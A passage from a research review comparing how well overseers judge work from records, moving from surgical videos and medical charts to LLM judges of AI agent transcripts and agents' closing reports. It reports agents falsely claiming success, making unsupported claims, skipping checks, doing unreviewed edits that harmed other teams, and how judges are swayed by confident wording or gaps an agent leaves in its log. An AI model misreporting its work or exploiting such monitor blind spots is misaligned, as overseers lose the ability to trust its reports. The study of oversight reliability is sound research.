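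The evidence on later results is also mixed. The University Record's *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success* reports that surgeons' ratings had no relation to the health or weight loss of 3,631 bypass patients after a year. But Stenger (2020) reports that colon cancer patients of higher-rated surgeons survived significantly longer. Reviewers can apparently see some of what determines whether a patient bleeds soon after surgery, but weight a year later depends on much that happens outside the operating theatre.

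### Crowds rate surgeons

Surgeons have little time to rate videos, so some researchers have paid lay people online to do it. In *Measuring to Improve*, Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016) collected 76 clips of 12 surgeons removing a prostate with a surgical robot. Twenty-five fellow surgeons made 351 ratings in 15 days, and 680 lay people who had passed a qualifying test made 2,990 in 38 hours. When the researchers combined each group's ratings for each surgeon, the two groups' scores correlated at 0.78 for general skill and 0.74 for skill in reconnecting the bladder to the urethra.

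The crowd and the fellow surgeons agreed best on which surgeons were weakest, but the crowd's scores varied much less. On general skill, the crowd's scores ranged from 19.2 to 20.9, while the fellow surgeons' ranged from 15.8 to 21.7. If fellow surgeons set a minimum score to identify unsafe operators and a hospital applied it to the crowd's scores, every surgeon could therefore pass.

Agreement with experts doesn't establish that a crowd can predict what happens to patients. If two ratings correlate at *a*, and the second correlates with an outcome at *b*, the first rating's correlation with the outcome can lie anywhere in the range

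*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If the crowd's ratings have a correlation of 0.78 with experts' ratings, and experts' ratings have a rank correlation of 0.54 with avoiding complications, as they did in Illinois, then the crowd's correlation with avoiding complications could be anything from about −0.1 to 0.95. Only comparing the crowd's ratings directly with patients' results can determine the actual correlation.

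UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017) describes how Ghani and colleagues later compared lay ratings of surgeons with the results of 2,256 patients. In four hours, 285 lay people made 867 ratings of 29 surgeons reconnecting the bladder. Patients of the eight top-rated surgeons needed significantly fewer replacement catheters and readmissions than patients of the seven bottom-rated surgeons, but were just as likely to lose too much blood. So lay raters could see something that mattered to patients. The comparison did not include ratings by surgeons, so we can't tell whether experts would have predicted more.

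*Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder operation and got a worse result. The study used videos of eight operations to remove a cancerous oesophagus, with a clip of up to ten minutes from each of eight phases. Two experts and more than 30 lay people scored every clip on depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency and handling of tissue. The experts also watched the full videos, which averaged three and a half hours, and scored them on a detailed scale made for this operation.

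The experts and the crowd gave the clips the same average score, 14.34, but disagreed about which clips were good. Ketel and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect, and considered anything below 0.7 unacceptable. The correlation was 0.18 for single clips and 0.42 for whole operations.

| Correlation of total clip scores with | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
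| Experts' detailed scores for the full operation | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Blood loss | −0.81 | −0.39 |
| Length of operation | −0.19 | −0.15 |

Experts learned more than the crowd from the same clips, which suggests a difference in skill. But the study probably exaggerates the gap. The experts who scored the clips also gave the detailed scores, so an expert's unusual opinion of an operation would affect both. Blood is also visible on video, so the correlation with blood loss doesn't show that experts could predict anything the video didn't show. The study covered only eight operations, all by one team of four surgeons, so its results are very uncertain. The crowd's true correlation with the detailed scores could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.79.

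Reconnecting the bladder may be easier for lay people to judge because the task is short and much of the skill shows in the surgeon's hand movements. Someone who has never operated can see a surgeon fumble with a needle, but would need to know where the lymph nodes should be to recognise that some had been left behind. Adding more lay raters would not solve this problem, because averaging their ratings removes individual mistakes but not the ones they all make through ignorance.

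### What doctors' notes leave out

The people who scored surgical videos could see the surgeon work, but reviewers of general medicine often have only the patient's chart, which the doctor wrote. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) tested how well charts reflect what doctors do. Trained actors posing as patients visited 20 doctors at two American veterans' clinics. Each doctor saw eight cases covering four common conditions, for a total of 160 visits. After every visit, the actor reported what the doctor had done, and reviewers extracted the same information from the chart. The doctors also read written descriptions of the same cases, called vignettes, and said what they would do.

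The researchers scored the actors' reports, the vignettes and the charts against the same list of things that a good doctor should do. The doctors scored 76.2% on the actors' reports, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% on the charts. Because the criteria were the same, the 10.6-point difference between the actors' reports and the charts comes mainly from what the charts left out. A more skilled reader could not have recovered a question that the doctor asked but never wrote down.

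Larger studies have found the same pattern. In *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation*, 71 doctors saw 480 actors, and researchers scored only preventive care, such as vaccinations. The doctors' scores were 57% from the actors' reports, 54% from the vignettes and 46% from the charts. UCSF (2004) reports that vignettes were also significantly more accurate than charts in a study of 116 doctors at four hospitals and medical centres.

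Doctors' average scores were closer to the truth when based on their answers about imaginary patients (vignettes) than when based on their notes on real visits. But a vignette contains no information about any actual visit, so a reviewer can't use it to check whether a doctor examined a particular patient's feet. Vignettes can also overstate the quality of doctors' care. For some kinds of preventive care, vignette scores were as high as scores from the actors' reports or higher, perhaps because doctors mentioned steps that they skip when they are busy.

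Charts also contain things that didn't happen. Researchers compared the charts from 160 such visits with the actors' reports item by item and found that 6.4% of the items were false positives, meaning the doctor had recorded doing something that the actor said the doctor hadn't done. Some of these may be the actors' mistakes, since an actor can forget a question or miss part of an examination. But researchers who observed doctors in an emergency department also found that the doctors regularly overstated what they had done, particularly in the physical examination.

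False entries partly cancel out omissions in a chart's total score, which makes the chart look more accurate than it is. If the 6.4% applies to the same items as the scores above, the charts must have left out about 17% of the items, because 76.2 − 17.0 + 6.4 = 65.6. The total is only 10.6 points too low, but about 23% of the individual items would be wrong.

### Operation reports and video

Surgeons also write a report after each operation, and researchers at three Dutch centres compared such reports with video. During operations on 113 patients with bowel cancer, surgeons filmed short clips of key steps from a checklist. Reviewers judged whether the clips and the written reports gave enough information about each step, and did the same for the written reports of 113 similar patients from before the study.

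The older reports adequately described 52.5% of the steps, the videos adequately showed 78.5%, and the two together covered 85.1%. Reports were weakest on freeing and removing the diseased part of the bowel, where they adequately described only 35.1% of the steps. Almost every report recorded that the surgeon had sent the removed tissue to pathology, but this does not show whether anyone had first checked that the whole tumour was out, while there was still time to remove more.

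Neither record was complete. Of 1,213 steps, 322 were clear on video but missing from the report, and 80 were in the report but not on video. Surgeons may have done those 80 steps off camera, because they decided when to start and stop recording and often worked on blood vessels outside the body, where the camera inside the patient couldn't see. In another 97 cases, surgeons ticked a step as filmed but the reviewers couldn't see it adequately. A written report can also explain why a surgeon left out a step, which video can't show.

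Reviewers in the Dutch study checked whether information was present and did not judge how good the operation was, so a reviewer with the video might still reach the same verdict as one with the report. Patients whose operations were filmed had about as many complications as the others, but this mostly shows that filming did not change how surgeons operated.

### Comparison with an agent's log

The basketball study is the only one of these experiments to vary both the reader and the amount of evidence. It suggests that a reader's skill matters most when the record contains a subtle sign of the result but not the result itself. An agent's action log is often such a record. If the log shows that a relevant test failed, a lay reader may only need to find that line. If the agent never ran the test, an expert might still infer from the commands that the work is faulty. If the commands contain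 no sign of the fault either, the expert lacks the necessary evidence, like someone reading a medical chart that omits the examination.

None of these studies gave experts and lay people both a written report and a video of the same work, so they can't show how far expertise makes up for a poor record. An experienced surgeon would probably notice that a report doesn't mention inspecting the tissue, but would still have to ask whether the inspection happened. The studies also can't show whether reviewers failed to recognise a sign or recognised it but gave it too little weight, because reviewers gave scores or pressed keys without explaining what they had noticed.

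An action log is like a surgical video in that software records it, whereas the agent's closing message is more like a chart or an operation report, written from memory. But the agent chooses which commands to run, much as the Dutch surgeons chose what to film. It can leave a gap in the log without making a false statement, for example by never opening a file after changing it.

Surgical skill may also be easier to see than the quality of an agent's work. A surgeon's clumsiness tends to show throughout an operation, so a short clip can reveal it. An agent can carry out a hundred correct steps and then enter one wrong account number, and a general impression of competence will not help a reader find the error. Surgeons who rate their peers also get feedback that reviewers of agents often lack.

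The success of surgical ratings therefore supports using transcripts to compare agents more strongly than it supports using them to approve single runs. Birkmeyer and colleagues needed ten or more raters per video and thousands of patients to show that the ratings were informative on average. An overseer deciding whether to release one refund or accept one change to a program has only a single run to judge. The closest surgical evidence for that kind of decision comes from the three small studies of individual operations, which cover 240 patients in total.

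## How often do LLM judges of agent transcripts get the outcome right?

LLM judges routinely have to decide whether a single run succeeded, whereas surgeons' ratings are a poor guide to how a single operation went. On web tasks, the better judges match human labels in roughly 80 to 90% of cases. That figure means little unless we also know how many failed runs the judges mark as successes and what the human labelers could see.

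### Judges of web agents in 2024 and 2025

WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites that He and colleagues published in 2024, included an early judge. The judge is a model that can read images, and it uses the screenshots of a run and the agent's final answer to decide whether the agent completed the task. Rosset and colleagues report that this judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70, which matched the agreement between people.

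*AgentRewardBench*, published in April 2025, tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs. Four agents had attempted five sets of web tasks, including shopping, forum posts and office software, and experts labelled every run as a success or a failure. Two people labelled some of the runs, all by one agent on a set of tasks called WebArena, and they agreed 89.3% of the time. The results are dated because newer models have replaced all the judges.

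| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the final page as structured text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a screenshot of the final page | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the final page as structured text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an older judge that reads a summary of changes to the pages | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' official rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |

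No judge reached 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs that each one passed were failures. The experts labelled 27% of the 1,302 runs as successes. If that share also holds for the runs used to test the judges, the GPT-4o judge passed only about 14% of all failed runs and was right about 86% of the time, compared with 73% for a judge that rejected every run.

The official checks rarely passed bad work but wrongly rejected 44% of the successes. For example, one task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the check accepted only the park's name and rejected the answer.

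Both methods also ranked two agents in the wrong order on WebArena. The experts put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's at 33.3%, but Qwen scored higher under both the rules (29.5% to 25.6%) and the GPT-4o judge (52.6% to 50.0%). The judge overestimated Qwen's success rate by 19 points and the GPT-4o agent's by 8. Averaging over many runs does not correct for a judge being more lenient towards one agent.

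### Why the judges passed failed runs

Some errors came from missing evidence. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page, but the agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. A judge without screenshots could not see the layout, so it accepted the agent's claim.

In other cases the judge had the information it needed but still made a mistake. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart, told the user so and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Recognising this mistake takes no special knowledge of shopping websites. Judges also repeated agents' false claims. For example, one agent said a search filter was in place after several failed attempts to apply it, and the judge repeated this.

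One error is harder to classify. An agent found the driving time the user wanted but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and did not object to the agent's last action. It may not have recognized what that action meant, or it may have recognized it but given it too little weight.

Showing a judge the final page as well as the agent's actions and reasoning improved its precision only slightly. A judge based on GPT-4o mini reached 60.7% precision when it saw only the actions and reasoning, 64.5% when it also saw a screenshot of the page, and 62.1% when it saw both a screenshot and a text version.

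The labels are also disputable. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful, and the expert considered 8 of them failures. In one, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. The expert may have applied a stricter standard in some of these cases, but a judge that agreed with the expert would have been scored as wrong on all 8.

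### How the Universal Verifier works

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft described a more elaborate judge called the Universal Verifier. It relies only on the record and never opens the website, but it splits its review into many small questions.

1. A model writes a rubric, which is a list of separate scoring criteria, from the task alone. In early versions, one model call wrote and scored the rubric, and it tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done.
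2. The model scores the criteria using only the text of the agent's actions. This makes it easier to notice claims that the agent had no basis for.
3. The model rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion and selects the best few for each one. A decisive screenshot from the middle of a long run can therefore still count.
4. The model writes down what the selected screenshots show. It also drops criteria that turn out not to apply.
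5. The model scores the rubric again. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot takes precedence.
6. A separate pass looks for side effects that no rubric would anticipate. One agent, asked only to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor, had put the sensor in the shopping cart.
7. The model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

A final step identifies where the run went wrong. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls, most of them in parallel.

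The process score is the points earned divided by the points available on the rubric criteria that apply. One task was to find the cost of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the cost. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77, just below the 0.8 needed to count as a success. If there had been no direct flights, the cost criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9.

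The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict, separate from the process score. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password can get full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because the user has not received the product.

This careful reading can find small errors. For example, the verifier noticed that an agent had reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, when the paper's abstract, which the agent had opened, gave 2.8%.

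### How far people agree with the verifier

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with WebVoyager's judge and with WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025. WebJudge extracts the key points of a task, picks the most relevant screenshots and reads the agent's actions, but ignores the agent's final answer. In its original tests, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time.

The new comparison used two sets of runs by a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled another 106. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that the judge marks as failed.

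| Judge and model | Microsoft set: kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate | Browserbase set: kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
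| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85% of its original tasks but was right on only 48% of the Browserbase runs. A judge's accuracy in one test is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other agents and tasks.

The newer model accounts for part of the verifier's advantage. Switching both older judges to GPT-5.2 made them much stricter, so they had fewer false positives but rejected more good work. The verifier still had the highest kappa on both sets, so its design also seems to matter. But its developers had tested successive versions on the Microsoft set, so the kappa of 0.64 probably overstates how well it does on new runs.

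The verifier still rejected almost a third of successful runs. Few runs in the Browserbase set succeeded, so the verifier's error rates imply that only about 60 to 65% of the runs it passed there were successes. This precision is no better than that of the best judges in AgentRewardBench, even though the verifier passed a smaller share of failed runs.

In the study by Rosset and colleagues, the verifier's verdicts matched the Browserbase annotators' initial, independent labels with a kappa of 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that the independent labels marked as successful. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this is true only of the labels that the annotators gave after they had seen the verifier's verdict and reasoning.

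The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on outcomes after reading the verifier's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. Many of these changes may have been right. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator had passed the run because the agent applied the right filters, then learned from the verifier that a cheaper car was visible in the results. But the study doesn't show how often the verifier corrected the annotators and how often it merely persuaded them.

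In both sets, the verifier is scored against the judgments of people who read the runs, and those people could make the same mistakes as the verifier. The choice of judge also affects published results. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of WebVoyager's tasks according to WebVoyager's judge, but on 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. WebVoyager's judge passes too many failures and the verifier rejects too many successes, so the true rate could lie in between.

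Desktop tasks seem no easier to judge, given how often the LLM judges in Sun and colleagues' study disagreed with the benchmarks' own checks.

### Tool calls with a known correct answer

When the correct answer is known, a program can replace human readers as the standard. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026) uses 3,808 artificial office tasks, each with a correct sequence of tool calls. Five models proposed sequences, but nobody ran them. A program compared each proposal with the correct sequence and scored it from 0 to 1 on four criteria: the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and whether they covered the request. Six LLM judges then scored each proposal on the same criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each.

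The resulting accuracy is a form of partial credit. On each point, it equals

1 − |program's score − judge's score|

so a judge that gives 1 where the program gives 0.75 is 75% accurate. Verma and colleagues made the tasks harder by wording the requests more vaguely, without changing the correct sequence. Accuracy fell for every judge, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judge did not have the correct sequence for comparison.

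On the hardest requests, judges without the correct sequence levelled off at about 77 to 82%, whatever their size. Results for individual pairs of judge and agent ran from 69% to 85%, but averaged over the five agents, all six judges were between 78% and 80%, from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. Combining the six judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone.

This similarity does not show that the judges were equally good at finding errors, because their instructions told them to give full marks by default. If a judge gave everything full marks, its accuracy would equal the agent's average score, so most of the result could reflect the quality of the agents' work. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, accuracy rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents, but by no more than 1 point for the others. They conclude that for capable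 agents, accuracy is limited mostly by the difficulty of the task.

A detailed rubric helped in some cases. One judge that had the correct sequence gained 4.8 to 6.5 points when it scored the four rubric items separately instead of writing a free-form assessment. A second judge, paired with a weaker agent, gained 3.9 points on easy requests but lost 0.8 on hard ones. In another test, letting a judge reason at length before its verdict changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

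Supplying the correct sequence improved some judges but lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the supplied order too strictly and marked down other orders that would also work. The program also marks down those other orders, so the judges must have deducted more than it did.

Gemini's results with a wrong sequence complicate this explanation. On hard requests to one agent, its accuracy was 84.6% without any sequence, and 78.9% with either the correct sequence or one from an unrelated task. If Gemini had been comparing the proposal closely with the supplied sequence, the unrelated one should have lowered its accuracy far more. Having any reference at all may have made it stricter.

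### Errors planted in research agents' work

Research agents search for information over many steps and write long reports, which have no single correct answer. So in *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) created pairs of runs or reports that differ by one known error. They had a language model insert the error in one place in one copy, and asked two people to confirm that the other copy didn't contain it. A judge scored each copy separately and was correct if it gave the original a higher score.

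| Judge | Errors in reasoning | Errors in tool use | Errors in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

These results show that judges often rate a run or report with a known error at least as highly as the original. Ties count as misses, so a judge can score below 50% without preferring the altered copies. The results don't measure how often judges get a run's outcome right, since a single bad step may not ruin a report.

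The judges had the most trouble checking whether the agent's claims matched its evidence. GPT-5.4 detected 91% of structural errors in tool use, although the percentages suggest there were only 11 such cases. It detected 55% of cases where the agent misrepresented or otherwise departed from a tool's output, and 37% of cases where a step lacked support.

Judges did much better when they scored individual steps instead of the whole run. For errors in reasoning, GPT-5.4's score rose from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. The errors were in the record in both conditions, so judges who read the whole run missed or underweighted many errors that they were able to recognise. However, some faults, such as a report that drifts off topic, are easier to see in the whole run.

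### Successful answers without evidence

A judge can also pass an answer that nothing in the run supports. In an example from *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a user asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied confidently that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. It had seen only a page of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement did not appear there.

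Nam and colleagues wrote 220 tasks for real websites and listed, for each one, the evidence an agent would have to see to justify an answer. A request for compact furniture for occasional guests, for example, requires evidence that someone can sleep on the item and that it fits in a small room. A judge then decided whether the answer seemed to complete the task, whether the agent had seen the necessary evidence, and whether that evidence supported the answer's main claims.

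The best agent, based on Gemini, appeared to succeed on 83.2% of tasks, but only 48.6% of its runs met all three conditions. In 12.7% of runs it gave a plausible answer without seeing the necessary evidence, and in 21.8% it saw the evidence but made claims that went beyond it. Some of these answers may still have been true, but an overseer who has only the transcript cannot tell which. A judge that checks only whether the answer looks complete will not detect the missing evidence or the unsupported claims.

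The judge in this study agreed with people on 91% of 126 runs, with a kappa of 0.86. Like the Universal Verifier, it first wrote down what the screenshots showed and then compared the answer with that evidence. When the same model judged the same runs directly from images, it agreed with people much less.

| What the judge received | Runs of 1–17 steps | Runs of 18–34 steps | Runs of 35–50 steps |
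|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence written down beforehand | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots at reduced resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Screenshots in groups of eight | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The runs were the same, so the extra errors came from how the judge read the record. Writing the evidence down can also introduce errors. In one run, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the extracted notes left out the relevant details, so the judge could no longer confirm the answer.

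### Verdicts on shortened records

In large systems, a judge may receive a shortened record instead of the full one. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (November 2026), Sheshanarayana and Goli tested whether correct verdicts stay correct when the record is shortened. Seven models judged about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, first with the full record and then with three shortened versions.

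| Change to the record | What the judge no longer sees | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Several operations appear as one action | The individual operations and their intermediate results | 31.0% |
| A sub-agent does part of the work | Everything the sub-agent did except its final result | 30.9% |
| A marker replaces the earlier history | The early part of the run | 20.3% |

When several operations appeared as one, judges instructed only to give a verdict lost 16% of their correct verdicts, nearly all by changing to a wrong one. Judges instructed to decide first whether the evidence was sufficient lost 35%, but mostly by giving no verdict. Giving no verdict is often safer than giving a wrong one, because an overseer can then ask for the full record.

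Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, which suggests that missing evidence caused most of the losses. But some verdicts were unstable. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23 to 33% of the lost verdicts. The study also leaves out any wrong verdicts that became right, because it counts only verdicts that started out correct. Overall accuracy must therefore have fallen by less than the table might suggest. Real systems often replace old history with a written summary instead of a bare marker, which might preserve more verdicts if the summary is good but could do more harm if it is misleading.

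A newer model can be better than an older one at some kinds of judgment and worse at others. With the full record and simple instructions, Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, judged single steps with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type of label) of 65%, compared with 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also scored higher at choosing the better of two runs, at 72% compared with 53%. But it scored lower at judging whether a run was safe, at 57% compared with 62%. None of these studies used the most capable models of December 2026 as judges, so those models' accuracy could be considerably higher.

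### A question that is easy to judge

Some questions about a run are much easier to judge. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied agents that share files but work on separate tasks. Suppose Alice needs a change to a file Bob owns. She should ask a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable, so Bob makes the change as a favour. An LLM judge was reportedly right 98% of the time about whether an agent had done such a favour.

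The definition of a favour leaves little to interpret. The file's owner must make an unreviewed change that the other agent's task needs. Offers, promises, failed attempts and unrelated edits do not count. A judge with the messages and the edit log can find the request, the edit and who made it, without having to decide whether the edit was good.

It is harder to judge whether the favour did any harm. Bob's edit might break a service that belongs to Dave, who isn't part of the conversation, and neither the messages nor the edit would necessarily show this. Choudhury and colleagues used hidden tests to measure such harm. On tasks designed so that a favour could cause damage, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed an absent team.

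## What happens when the agent's own account is the evidence for what it did?

An agent that handles refunds, bookings or transfers usually ends by telling the customer what it did. This closing message is the easiest part of a transcript to read, so an overseer short of time may rely on it. But the agent can report an action it never took or deny one it did take. Its message can also be true but omit that the agent broke the rules.

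### Reports of actions that never happened

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report success after failing. Most of the data come from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and cover 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families.

A program compared the final state of each run with the goal and found 1,730 failures. Advani then searched the closing messages of the failed runs for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human labels for 200 of the runs matched the results of the phrase search 91.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86.

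The second dataset contains 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, which simulates apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an AppWorld agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database, so these labels don't depend on how the agent words a message. Advani left out agents that stopped without writing either, and two agent designs that never wrote "fail".

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
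|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | None |

Most customer-service runs succeeded, so false successes made up only 6% of the total. The AppWorld agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and failed much more often. Agents using the two designs that Advani kept wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false.

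False success may be rare in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer can check the result independently. But Advani had only one setting where the customer could do this, so other differences between the tasks could also explain it. Models also differed widely, with false successes making up 13% of GPT-5.2's customer-service failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking.

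The customer-service label "false success" is broader than it sounds. It applies to any run where the closing message reports a completed action and the final state is wrong in any way. It could therefore include a run where the agent truthfully reports a refund but forgets to change an address.

### Five judges and five prompts

For about 300 of the customer-service runs, Advani asked five LLM judges whether the agent had completed the task, using five prompts with each judge. The first gave the judge the full transcript, the second removed the closing message, and the third added a checklist that included whether the tools had returned errors. The fourth removed everything the agent had written to the customer, and the fifth had the judge go through the run turn by turn. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is chance.

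| Judge | Full transcript | No closing message | Checklist | No agent messages | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

No combination exceeded 0.65, and with only about 200 runs in each comparison, most of the scores are hard to distinguish from chance. Three of the judges also read the full transcript with the task's specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken. Even with both, Sonnet reached only 0.63. It could have checked the transcript against the list, so a lack of evidence probably wasn't its main problem.

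To find out what misled the judges, Advani compared their scores for false successes and honest failures. All these runs had failed, so a good judge would rate them about equally likely to be failures, but the judges rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed in 70 to 82% of pairs. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages as confident reports of success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

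Confident wording therefore affects verdicts, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also favoured false successes when the prompt left out all of the agent's messages. They may have been responding to the agent's actions, since an agent that gives up often makes no changes or hands the customer to a human.

Three of the judges also assessed 200 AppWorld runs from the sequence of calls each agent made. The best AUROC was 0.54, from GPT-4o with a reminder that an agent cannot change anything just by reading data. Sonnet's score fell from 0.37 to 0.27 when it received the task and this reminder. Advani concludes that the judges took a long series of actions as a sign of success, but gives no figure for this effect.

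The AppWorld score also doesn't show that the judges got the outcomes wrong. All 200 runs were failures, half of them false successes and half honest failures. A judge that correctly and confidently rejected every run would have scored 0.5.

Judges can catch false claims that are easier to spot than a refund for the wrong amount. In one case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote in a welcome email that the staff handbook was attached, but its tool call included no attachment. The LLM judge noticed this, and generally recognised when an agent claimed success but its tool calls showed otherwise.

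### Why simple classifiers did better

Advani also trained classifiers that count words and pairs of words, give more weight to those that appear in few runs, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. One reached an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in its training data. A similar classifier that used only the sequence of AppWorld calls reached 0.95.

The customer-service result suggests that the transcripts contained useful signs that the judges missed or misused. The classifiers learned from thousands of runs with known outcomes, whereas the judges had no labelled examples. Kahneman and Klein consider such feedback necessary for good intuition. The signs are also only statistical, so a phrase that often accompanies failure can justify a closer look at a run, but it doesn't prove that the refund is missing.

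Some of the classifier's success may come from how Advani made the labels. Its most useful phrases included "successfully" and "has been", which Advani also used to identify false successes. True successes did not have to contain such phrases, so the classifier could have learned the selection rule. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most useful words and phrases, which barely changed the score. But in that check, the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test runs, so the classifier could have recognised the tasks on which agents tend to fail.

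The classifier also did much worse in a new domain. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67, close to the best judge's 0.64. A simpler version reached 0.83 after training on 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain.

On AppWorld, the classifier learned to separate false successes from honest failures, while the judges had to say whether the agent had finished the task. The classifier's score of 0.95 shows that a classifier can predict from an agent's calls whether the agent will admit failure, but it doesn't show that the calls are enough to tell whether the agent failed.

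Advani's practical comparison of the classifier with the best judge is also misleading. If people review the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, the classifier reportedly finds 72% of false successes and the judge only 13%. But the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and 45% of the judge's. At that 45% rate, even a perfect judge could find only 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs.

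The study is good evidence that these five judges handled false success badly in customer service, but weaker evidence of how much better a classifier would do elsewhere. None of the five is among the newest models, so current judges may do better.

### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

A more controlled experiment can separate missing evidence from evidence that the judge overlooked. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk, took runs in which the agent did everything correctly, and used a program to introduce a single fault into copies of them. In one kind of fault, the agent issued a refund without checking the customer's eligibility. The final reply was the same with and without the fault.

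A judge based on a small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, first read only the customer's request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the kind of fault. It flagged the correct originals just as often because it received the same text, so even the 76% rate is not evidence that it could detect the faults.

When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points, so the instruction mattered as well as the evidence.

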